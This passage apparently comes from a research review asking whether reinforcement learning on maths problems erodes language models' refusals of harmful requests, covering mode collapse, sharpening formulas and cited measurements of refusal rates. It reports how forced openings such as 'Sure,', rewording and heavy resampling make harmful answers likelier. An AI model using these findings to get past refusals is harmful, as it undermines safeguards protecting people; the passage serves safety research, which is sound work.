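The probabilities stop changing when each mode's probability is proportional to its reward. In the running example, the common solution's logit falls at a rate of 0.2, the rarer solution's rises at 0.4, and the refusal's falls at 0.2. The correct solutions end at 50% each, and the refusal still ends at zero. The method removes sharpening but not selection, so it would not prevent the loss of a refusal that receives no reward.

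*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) argues for the same even split among correct answers, because an even split would preserve the most probability in the worst case if some unknown set of those answers stopped working. Its ideal policy also gives zero probability to incorrect outputs, which on a maths problem would include refusals.

In practice, inverse probability scaling estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group of sampled responses. Sinha and colleagues added it to GRPO and trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the share of valid answers that the trained model could produce from 16% to 44% on causal inference, from 32% to 90% on 3D reconstruction, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean expressions. The estimate is crude in small groups, and with four responses per group the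 causal inference figure was only 18%.

Another of their experiments tests whether an entropy bonus is enough to preserve a rarer outcome. In a grid world, two destinations gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both destinations early in training, but later went to the one with more paths on nearly every attempt. The bonus encouraged varied moves but didn't preserve the rarer outcome. This is a toy problem, but we would expect this failure from the distinction between token entropy and mode entropy.

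### Solution modes before and after RLVR

d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the loss of modes in language models with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. Its five domains are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and meal planning under constraints. The program that marks an answer also identifies which solution it used, so a change of wording does not count as a new mode. Each domain has 384 training problems and 128 test problems at each difficulty level.

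Their diversity score is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is solution $c$'s share of the correct responses. In the running example, the correct solutions have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the score is 0.44. The score falls to about 0.16 when the split reaches 91% to 9%. It excludes wrong answers, so a model cannot raise it simply by becoming more accurate.

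Qwen2.5-3B was trained on each of the five domains with three algorithms (GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL), with five runs per combination. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest loss was in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr.GRPO.

This is good evidence that RLVR removes rare kinds of response even when they are correct. The test problems were new to the model, so these responses also disappeared on prompts outside the training set, though only on prompts of the same kind.

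Extra training did not bring the lost solutions back. Extending Dr.GRPO training of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 8 passes over the data to 12 raised the average diversity score from 0.004 to 0.013, which is still close to zero. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts (best@8) fell from 44.4% to 43.4%. In Python, only 1.5% of the updates carried any training signal from new responses, because most groups of responses were either all correct or all wrong.

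d'Aliberti and colleagues then saved one example of every correct solution the model found and trained on the saved examples equally often. With this replay added to 8 passes of Dr.GRPO, best@8 was 74.8% and the diversity score 0.376. Replay works because a rare solution no longer has to turn up in a fresh sample to be reinforced. It saves only answers that the checker accepts, however, so a refusal of a maths problem would never enter the store.

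They also tested seven commercial and open models trained by other developers. The models averaged between 1.17 and 1.47 effective solutions per problem, where an even split between two solutions would count as 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 hard graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same graph were identical, compared with about 19% if it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings. Without pre-RLVR versions of these models, nobody can tell how much of the concentration RLVR caused.

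Some of the missing solutions still had a little probability. With reasoning switched off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's sampling temperature from 1 to 2, which makes unlikely tokens likelier, increased the average number of distinct correct solutions in eight attempts from 0.96 to 1.15, while accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.9%. A kind of response that seems to have disappeared at ordinary settings may only have become very rare.

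### Late training and the loss of rare successes

Rare kinds of response can keep disappearing after accuracy stops improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of maths problems for 20 passes, with eight responses per problem. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

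A problem counts as solvable in 256 attempts if the model succeeds just once. A model with a true success rate of one in eight is almost certain to do so. Training on that problem can make success more frequent, but it can hardly raise the 256-attempt score, and it continues to favour the solutions the model already produces most often. By the end of the run, 64% of the training problems had seven or eight correct responses out of eight, up from 16%.

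Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The 256-attempt score then rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Whether RLVR causes the loss of rare successes therefore depends on which problems it trains on.

### When the rarer mode takes over

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a simple rule that rarer kinds of response lose probability. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch so that they knew exactly which kinds of answer each model had seen. The training data combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM's answers are Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. They then applied RLVR on grade-school maths problems.

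A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass over the problems, and most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end of training.

The format that took over was not always the most common one at the start. In another 150-million-parameter model, 62% of answers initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used the TinyGSM format, but reinforcement learning made the TinyGSM format dominant within one pass. Sharpening alone would have favoured the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

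Selection can explain this reversal if the rarer format is accurate enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the rarer format were correct 50% of the time, the common format were correct 20% of the time, and all other answers were wrong. The average reward would be 0.264. The rarer format's logit would rise at 0.28 × (0.5 − 0.264) ≈ 0.066, and the common format's would fall at about 0.040. These accuracies are invented, but in most of the runs the format that took over was the most accurate one at the start.

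Two other runs fit neither explanation well. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares stayed similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and overall accuracy dropped. In a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen all three formats, prose answers became dominant although they were the rarest at the start and TinyGSM answers were more accurate, possibly because the larger model could improve its prose answers faster during training. A theoretical model with one fixed reward per mode can't represent such a change in a format's success rate.

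In the 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats, raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the minority prose answers. Single-attempt accuracy ended at a similar level, and the 64-attempt score stayed stable. Those runs used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. With GRPO, a newer algorithm, the TinyGSM format took over even under the stronger penalty. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because their GRPO code applies the penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

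The training method also affected how far the model shifted towards one format. In each round of expert iteration, the model generates answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the *original* model trains on them. This produced only a mild shift, and lower accuracy than PPO. Both methods used the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain the near-total shift under PPO.

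## Whether refusal is the rare response to harmful requests

Most requests to a chat model are harmless, so it rarely refuses overall. But the third premise holds only if the model refuses a given harmful prompt less than half the time.

### Base models

Many base models refuse harmful requests, though they have had no separate training in refusal. On average, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of 100 harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states, however, that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

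The refusal rate varies a lot between base models and with the text around the request. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13% when the prompt was a plain exchange between a user and an assistant, and 100% when an introduction described the assistant as helpful and polite.

The 48% figure is the share of prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one response per prompt. It doesn't measure the probability of refusal on each prompt. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.4 would probably count as answered, and one with a probability of 0.6 as refused.

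In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt from the base model Olmo-3-7B. The model refused in 56.3% of its responses to 200 unsafe prompts and 5.5% of its responses to 250 safe ones. An automated judge labelled 27.3% of the responses to unsafe prompts as harmful, and some responses neither refused nor gave harmful help. Before any safety training, the model therefore refused these unsafe prompts about twice as often as it gave harmful help.

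Some of this refusal probably comes from chatbot text in the pretraining data. Web pages collected since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain its refusals, and some developers add synthetic instruction data or filter out unsafe text. Olmo's training data is public, and Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from it with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". But chatbot text can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 also refused and its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations its chat version gave.

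Developers can also add safety text to pretraining on purpose. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 1.01%. Base models therefore have no typical refusal rate, and researchers need to measure the starting rate for each RL run that begins from one.

The first few tokens of the response have a large effect on a base model's refusal rate. Wang and colleagues fixed the opening of Olmo's responses and let the model continue:

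| Opening of the response | Refusal, unsafe prompts (%) | Harmful responses, unsafe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 56.3 | 27.3 |
| "Sure," | 17.7 | 56.5 |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3 | 42.4 |
| "Okay" after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9 | 0.2 |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4 | 0.1 |

Olmo refuses more than twice as often when its response starts with "Okay" after a blank line as when it starts with the other version of "Okay", though the two differ in little more than spacing. The blank-line version also improves Olmo's maths, and RLVR on maths raised its probability on maths problems from 0.14 to 0.65. If RLVR also made it more likely on harmful prompts, Olmo would refuse more. In Qwen3-14B, RLVR raised the probability of the opening "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58. The Qwen models' maths openings behaved like "Sure," on harmful prompts, so a similar increase there would reduce refusal.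 Sharpening can't explain why an opening that started at 0.04 became so common, so the starting refusal rate may not always predict whether refusals rise or fall.

### Chat models, prompt by prompt

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four chat models refuse each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered 876 harmful prompts from two standard benchmarks 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Average refusal rates ranged from 78.5% for Gemma 3 to 92.5% for Qwen 3.

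The models refused most prompts almost every time. In 87% of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, none of the 20 responses fully complied. In the other 13%, compliance was often common, and the median expected number of attempts to get full compliance was two.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had more than one label among their 20 responses. Many of these differences were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some differences were errors by the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses.

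The least stable prompts were mostly about copyright. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Copyright requests got full compliance 46% of the time. Refusal is therefore least stable mainly on requests where it is debatable whether the model should refuse.

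Twenty responses are too few to distinguish a refusal rate of 95% from one of 99.9%, because a model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time has a 36% chance of refusing it 20 times in a row. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 to each of 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries with greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them with 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B's chat version, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

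The probability of a harmful answer is often very small. If it is one in 10,000, there is a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. So when a typical chat model gets a plainly harmful request, compliance is the rare response, and sharpening would remove the harmful answers.

### What sharpening does to a refusal probability

A simple formula makes this prediction precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a model refuses a prompt, and suppose that every other response counts as compliance. Sharpening raises both probabilities to a power $a$ greater than 1 and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

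$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

Equivalently, it raises the odds of refusal to the power $a$. A refusal probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1, which become 729 to 1 when $a = 3$. A probability of 0.5 doesn't change.

| Refusal probability before | After, $a = 2$ | After, $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

The middle row shows that sharpening changes a refusal probability slowly when it starts near 50%. Lowering it from 0.48 to 0.1 would take a power of about 27. A base model that refused every harmful prompt 48% of the time would therefore refuse only slightly less often under moderate sharpening, though real base models are unlikely to be so uniform.

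The formula describes the result of sharpening. It is not derived from GRPO, which doesn't score responses to prompts outside the training set. The fourth premise is about whether similar sharpening happens on those prompts.

For a more realistic case, take 100 harmful prompts. The model refuses 80 of them with probability 0.95 and the other 20 with probability 0.2. With $a = 3$, sharpening has these effects:

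| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on each of the 80 prompts | 95% | 99.99% |
| Refusal rate on each of the 20 prompts | 20% | 1.5% |
| Average refusal rate over all 100 | 80% | 80.3% |
| Chance of at least one compliance in 32 samples, on each of the 80 | 81% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one refusal in 32 samples, on each of the 20 | 99.9% | 39% |

The average refusal rate barely changes, but the model behaves differently on individual prompts. On the 20 prompts, refusal drops from one response in five to one in 65. On the 80, repeating a request 32 times would usually have produced at least one compliant response before sharpening, but would almost never do so afterwards. Prompts with mixed outcomes move towards always being refused or always being answered, and a benchmark that reports only the average could miss this polarisation.

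Sharpening can also either raise or lower the same average refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the time overall. If it refuses every prompt with probability 0.7, sharpening with $a = 3$ raises the average to 93%. If it always refuses half of the prompts and refuses the other half with probability 0.4, the same sharpening lowers the average to 61%. So refusal can fall overall even when most responses are refusals, and predicting the change requires sampling several responses per prompt before training.

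### Sampling temperature as a test

Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens a model's next-token probabilities without any training, so it offers a rough test of the formula. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the choice between refusing and complying depends on a single token, and only two tokens are possible there, this is exactly the formula above with $a = 1/T$. A temperature of 0.5 corresponds to $a = 2$, and greedy decoding is the limit as $a$ goes to infinity.

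The assumption about a single token is reasonable for some chat models. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 91 greedy refusals on a set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". In all seven models tested, a simple classifier could also use the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal.

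The formula predicts that mixed outcomes become rarer at lower temperatures, and Larsen found this in all four models. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the label changed at least once across five seeds:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
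| 1.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

Greedy decoding (T = 0) should give the same response every time. Larsen attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences in the computation and to noise in the judge's labels.

Average compliance did not rise or fall steadily with temperature, and it was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that responses at this temperature may be less coherent and so fail to help with the request. Sharpening could also contribute. If the models mostly complied with some of the mixed prompts, a lower temperature would increase compliance on those prompts, while compliance could fall only slightly on prompts they almost always refused. Larsen's results don't separate these explanations.

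Raising the temperature above 1 flattens the distribution instead. At T = 2, the formula would lower a refusal probability of 0.99 to 0.91. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* finds that Qwen2.5's internal features associated with refusal were active less often in the first few tokens at T = 2 than at T = 1, while comparable control features did not change. More randomness can therefore make an otherwise reliable refusal less likely, which is the opposite of what the refusal hypothesis requires.

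Under greedy decoding, the three chat models mentioned earlier refused 90% of harmful requests, and Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of Angell and colleagues' queries harmfully. If RLVR changed these models only by sharpening each next-token choice, we would expect them to keep refusing most harmful requests even after entropy had collapsed completely, because sampling would then match greedy decoding.

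### Sharpening whole responses

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, study a kind of sharpening that raises the probability of each complete response to the power $a$. They prove that this differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens one token at a time. Sharpening whole responses favours a first token that leads to a few very likely continuations over one that leads to many unlikely ones.

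The difference matters here because refusals tend to be short and formulaic, while compliant answers are longer and can vary much more. Suppose that mode $m$ has total probability $p_m$, spread evenly over $N_m$ different texts. Each text has probability $p_m/N_m$, so after sharpening the mode's total weight is

$$w_m = N_m\left(\frac{p_m}{N_m}\right)^a = p_m^a\,N_m^{\,1-a}$$

This reduces to the earlier formula when both modes contain equally many texts, but it gives compliance less weight when compliance is spread over more texts than refusal. For example, if refusal starts with probability 0.2 spread evenly over 10 texts, and compliance with 0.8 spread evenly over 1,000, then with $a = 3$ refusal ends at about 99%, whereas the two-mode formula gives 1.5%.

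These text counts are invented, but they show that a minority mode can become the majority under whole-response sharpening. If most responses were already refusals, their share would still grow, as long as refusals are less varied than compliant answers. In that case, refusal can decline only if it starts in the minority, and even then it may not.

It isn't clear which version describes RLVR better. Karan and Du note that the responses of RL-trained models concentrate where the base model already assigns high probability. They nearly matched GRPO's accuracy on maths, without any training, by sampling from an approximation of the whole-response version. This makes whole-response sharpening at least a plausible description of what RLVR does on maths, but it is little evidence about what RLVR does on harmful requests.

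### Where refusal starts in the minority

Some chat models refuse harmful requests less than half the time. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. In *RefusalBench* (2026), recent models' strict refusal rates on the same biology prompts ranged from 0.6% for models including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Some of those prompts were legitimate research questions, so a low rate is not always a failure, but the range shows how much the starting refusal rate depends on the model.

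Models that learned to reason by imitation are another candidate. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested two models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They generated up to 25 responses to each of 2,446 prompts and scored each response from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for full and convincing compliance. The mean score was 0.62 for the Llama model and 0.65 for the Qwen model. Since no response can score above 1, refusals made up at most 38% and 36% of their responses.

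About 1,000 of the prompts were deliberately borderline between harmful and harmless, which lowers these rates. GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reinforcement learning for safety, averaged only 0.23 on the same set. DeepSeek documents no such safety training for the two smaller models.

When these models sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes comply, the written reasoning can determine which they do. Yamaguchi and colleagues had the Llama-based model write five separate chains of reasoning about a request for help with identity theft. When the model continued from them, three always led to refusal and two always led to full compliance. Often the first sentence was enough to determine the outcome. When the reasoning began with "someone is asking me" how to commit the crime, the model refused in all 15 attempts. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do so, the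 model almost always complied.

For a prompt like this, the probability of refusal is roughly 0.6 before the reasoning starts and close to 0 or 1 after the first sentence of reasoning. Polarisation would then mean that one opening sentence replaced the other, and whether refusals became more or less common would depend on which opening the model already produced more often.

Rewording a harmful request can make refusal much less likely, even for a chat model that normally refuses. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful query 25 times without trying to deceive the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rephrasing raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45. Under the two-mode formula with $a = 3$, sharpening would lower that probability to 0.35, but it would make harmful answers more common for any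 rephrasing that pushed the probability above 0.5.

The third premise therefore holds for some base models, for chat and reasoning models with little safety training, and for a limited set of prompts to well-trained models, mostly borderline ones such as copyright requests. It is false for plainly harmful requests to a well-trained chat model, where sharpening alone should make refusal more reliable. If RLVR substantially reduces refusal on those requests, something other than sharpening must be responsible.

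## Whether the effect reaches prompts outside the training data

The fourth premise is that maths training also makes refusals of harmful requests rarer, in the same way that it makes minority responses rarer on maths problems.

### How an update on one prompt changes another

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. Each prompt $x$ has a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$, each strategy $z$ has trainable weights $\theta_z$, and the strategy's logit is $\theta_z^\top\phi(x)$.

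Training on a single maths prompt $x$ moves every $\theta_z$ along the direction $\phi(x)$. The logits on another prompt $x'$ therefore move by a fixed fraction of the movement on $x$, which the paper calls the feature overlap:

$$c(x',x) = \frac{\phi(x')^\top\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

If the only strategies are refusing, with probability $p$, and answering, then the log-odds of refusal, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, change on the new prompt by

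$$\Delta\,\text{log-odds}(x') = c(x',x)\,\cdot\,\Delta\,\text{log-odds}(x)$$

With zero overlap nothing changes on the new prompt, and with negative overlap the change goes the other way.

Suppose training lowers the probability of refusing a maths problem from 0.001 to 0.0001, which lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2.3. The table shows what would happen to two harmful prompts, one the model usually refuses and one it usually answers. The overlaps are invented, because Cheng and colleagues don't estimate them for real prompts.

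| Overlap with the maths problem | Refusal rate, starting at 95% | Refusal rate, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 16.6% |
| 0 | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| −0.1 | 96.0% | 23.9% |

Transfer shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount on both prompts, so with positive overlap refusal falls on both. Sharpening would instead multiply the log-odds, pushing refusal towards 100% on the first prompt and towards zero on the second. The direction of the transferred shift depends on what training favoured on the maths problem, not on which response was more common on the harmful prompt. If the effect reaches harmful prompts this way, the hypothesis no longer needs its third premise. It also has much less to do with entropy, because part of a preference for answering, learned on the maths problem, carries over to the harmful prompt.

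Cheng and colleagues prove which strategies survive on a target prompt after training on many prompts, in the limit of long training and a vanishingly small KL penalty. Each strategy gets a support score, the sum of the target prompt's overlaps with the training prompts on which that strategy is valid. Only the strategies with the highest score survive, and they keep their original proportions. Refusing is never valid on an ordinary maths problem, so its score is zero. If any answering strategy had a positive score, refusal would therefore disappear, however common it was at the start. If every answering strategy had a negative score, refusal would survive instead.

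Applying this theory to refusal requires the questionable assumption that declining a maths problem because the model cannot solve it and declining to help with a crime because it should not are the same strategy. The theory also assumes that the features stay fixed, although real training changes them, and that the training prompts' features are orthogonal, or at least linearly independent.

A more concrete route is through shared opening words, since responses to a maths problem and to a harmful request can begin with the same word. If training makes "Alright" a more common first word everywhere, it could change whether the model refuses, even if the probabilities of what follows that word stay the same.

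### Instruction following after maths training

The closest analogue to the refusal hypothesis is an experiment on instruction following. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR on 7,500 maths problems. They then sampled 32 responses to each prompt in two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and IFBench has 300 prompts with 58 other types of requirement. A program checks whether each response complies.

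The table gives the changes in percentage points. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response succeeds, and best@32 is the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | Change in pass@1 | Change in best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

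The models followed instructions more often on average, but fewer prompts had at least one successful response. Prompts with between 1 and 31 successes moved towards either 32 successes or none, so polarisation also occurred on prompts outside the training data. For Qwen3-8B-Base on IFEval, the fall in best@32 means a net decrease of about 53 prompts with any success. The model may still succeed occasionally on some of these prompts, since a true success rate of 2% would produce no successes in 32 attempts about half the time.

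Wei and colleagues trained each configuration once, with the same random seed. Sampling 32 responses measures how much one trained model varies, but not how much a second training run would differ from the first. The four rows of the table also come from only two maths runs. The pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because Jin and colleagues found the same combination on IFEval with 64 attempts per prompt, though they used one of the same two models.

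Polarisation can also make later training harder, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when the model's sampled answers all succeed or all fail. Wei and colleagues showed this in the opposite order, by training Qwen3-8B-Base on instruction following and then on maths. When maths training began, 33.6% of a fixed set of maths problems had mixed outcomes. After 20 steps only 1.6% did, while 50.8% always failed and 47.7% always succeeded. If maths training polarised refusal in the same way, a developer who ran safety RL on the model afterwards would have few refusals to reward on the prompts it should refuse.

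### Changes at the first token

Wei and colleagues took text written by the original model and compared the original and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position, to find where in a response the models had changed. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 nats, when they don't overlap.

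The first token had the highest average divergence in every comparison. For Qwen3-8B-Base after maths training, first-token divergence averaged 0.60 nats on problems from the AIME maths competition and 0.14 on both instruction-following benchmarks. On IFEval, one of those two benchmarks, the average beyond the 63rd token was 0.0015, excluding the end of the response. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first-token divergence was slightly higher on IFEval (0.17) than on AIME (0.13), so the effect isn't always weaker on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data.

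Most of these changes reordered options that the original model already ranked highly. Wei and colleagues examined the 10% of positions with the largest divergence. After maths training, 97% to 99% of the trained models' top choices on the two instruction-following benchmarks were among the original model's top three. Across all the training tasks and benchmarks, the range was 89% to 99%.

The first token of a maths answer was sometimes an exception. After training on instruction following, both models' top first token on AIME was "Answer", which had typically ranked 14th or lower in the original models, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. Sharpening would have made such an unlikely token even less likely. After training on maths, the top token was "Alright" or "To", and in Qwen3-8B-Base the new top token had originally ranked 6th, with a probability of 4.5%.

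To test whether a response's opening affects what follows, Wei and colleagues then forced the first token or the first few words without changing any weights. In models trained on instruction following, forcing a step-by-step opening, or one the original model tended to produce, raised best@32 on maths for both model families. Some of the lost ability therefore remained, but the models no longer produced the openings that led to it on their own. In the reverse test, forcing a direct-answer opening on the original models lowered best@32 for Qwen3-8B-Base but had a neutral or positive effect for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

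These interventions all measured success on maths. Forcing openings on instruction-following prompts after maths training would be a closer parallel to refusal, but Wei and colleagues did not test this. The only evidence about how maths training affects those prompts is that the largest changes occur at the opening.

The evidence for a link to refusal comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments with fixed openings, in which a maths opening made refusal more likely in some models and less likely in others. Neither paper measured how often maths training leads a model to begin its response to a harmful request with such an opening.

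### Attempts to protect the other task

Wei and colleagues further trained their maths-trained models on instruction following, using KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Without a penalty, maths accuracy fell sharply, and the two weaker penalties only delayed the fall. The strongest penalty largely preserved maths accuracy but gave the smallest gains in instruction following.

They tested the penalty only in this order, so their results don't show whether a KL penalty *during maths training* would preserve rare successes at instruction following, or rare refusals. The penalty usually applies to responses to the training prompts, so it can protect behaviour on other prompts only through the same shared weights that cause the damage.

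The effect of changing the starting point did not last either. Before training on instruction following, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 correct maths answers that all began with step-by-step reasoning. The milder version of this fine-tuning held direct-answer openings to 3% of AIME responses at step 70, but by step 100 every response began with a direct answer, whichever set of examples the model had been fine-tuned on. A preference for one opening can therefore last for a while and then disappear quickly, so a safety check early in training could miss the change.

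### What carries over to refusal

The instruction-following results show that maths training can make a rare kind of response rarer on prompts outside the training data while improving the average. Similarly, a model could stop refusing some prompts that it used to refuse occasionally, even if its overall refusal rate stays level or rises.

But the analogy is imperfect. Failing to follow an instruction is usually a mistake, and a more competent model will make fewer mistakes. Complying with a harmful request isn't a mistake of that kind, so there is no similar reason to expect the average refusal rate to rise. Refusal could also be more sensitive to changes in how responses begin, because it often depends on the first few tokens, whereas a response can break a rule about commas or word counts at almost any point. Finally, neither model that Wei and colleagues trained had the separate safety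 training that makes a chat model refuse most harmful requests almost every time.

Rare successes can survive, and even become more common, outside the training domain. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems and tested it on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved. The share of puzzles solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, and the single-attempt success rate (pass@1) rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, pass@1 also rose, but the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 100% to 97.5%. In their theory, whether a rare strategy becomes more or less likely on a new task depends on whether the training problems support it, not on its rarity alone.

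Transfer can be very strong when the test prompts resemble the training data. Song and colleagues found that maths training reduced the rate of "I don't know" answers to unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some settings. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of unanswerable maths word problems, the rate fell from 30% to 8%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, it rose to 85% instead. Adding these problems also raised abstention on unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99%, although all the added problems were maths.

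So a habit that a model learns on maths can spread to other subjects. That spread was unusually easy here, though, because the tests counted the same boxed phrase, "I don't know", that the modified training had rewarded. Safety refusals use different words and happen for a different reason, and these results don't show how far the effect would spread to them.

### Evidence that RL disturbs other behaviour little

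Other studies find that RL leaves most of a model's existing abilities intact. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, science questions and tool use, with GRPO and no KL penalty. Across dozens of models trained with different settings, scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval, barely changed as the model learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers, produced similar gains only with substantial losses on the other benchmarks.

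Their explanation is that RL learns from responses the model itself produces, and so moves it less. They measure the movement with KL divergence, which grows as one distribution gets further from another. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $P$. Among all the distributions that always succeed, the closest to the original is the original restricted to its successful responses, and its distance is

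$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln\frac{1}{P}$$

That is about 0.11 nats when the model succeeds 90% of the time, and 3.0 nats when it succeeds 5% of the time. Imitating another model's answers can require a much larger change, even if both models are always correct.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to this closest solution. The result is idealised, because the closest solution would keep all correct answers in their original proportions, whereas d'Aliberti and colleagues found that RLVR made rarer correct solutions disappear. The proof also covers only the task being trained, and the link to forgetting on other tasks is an observed correlation. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network ($R^2 = 0.96$) and 71% in language models.

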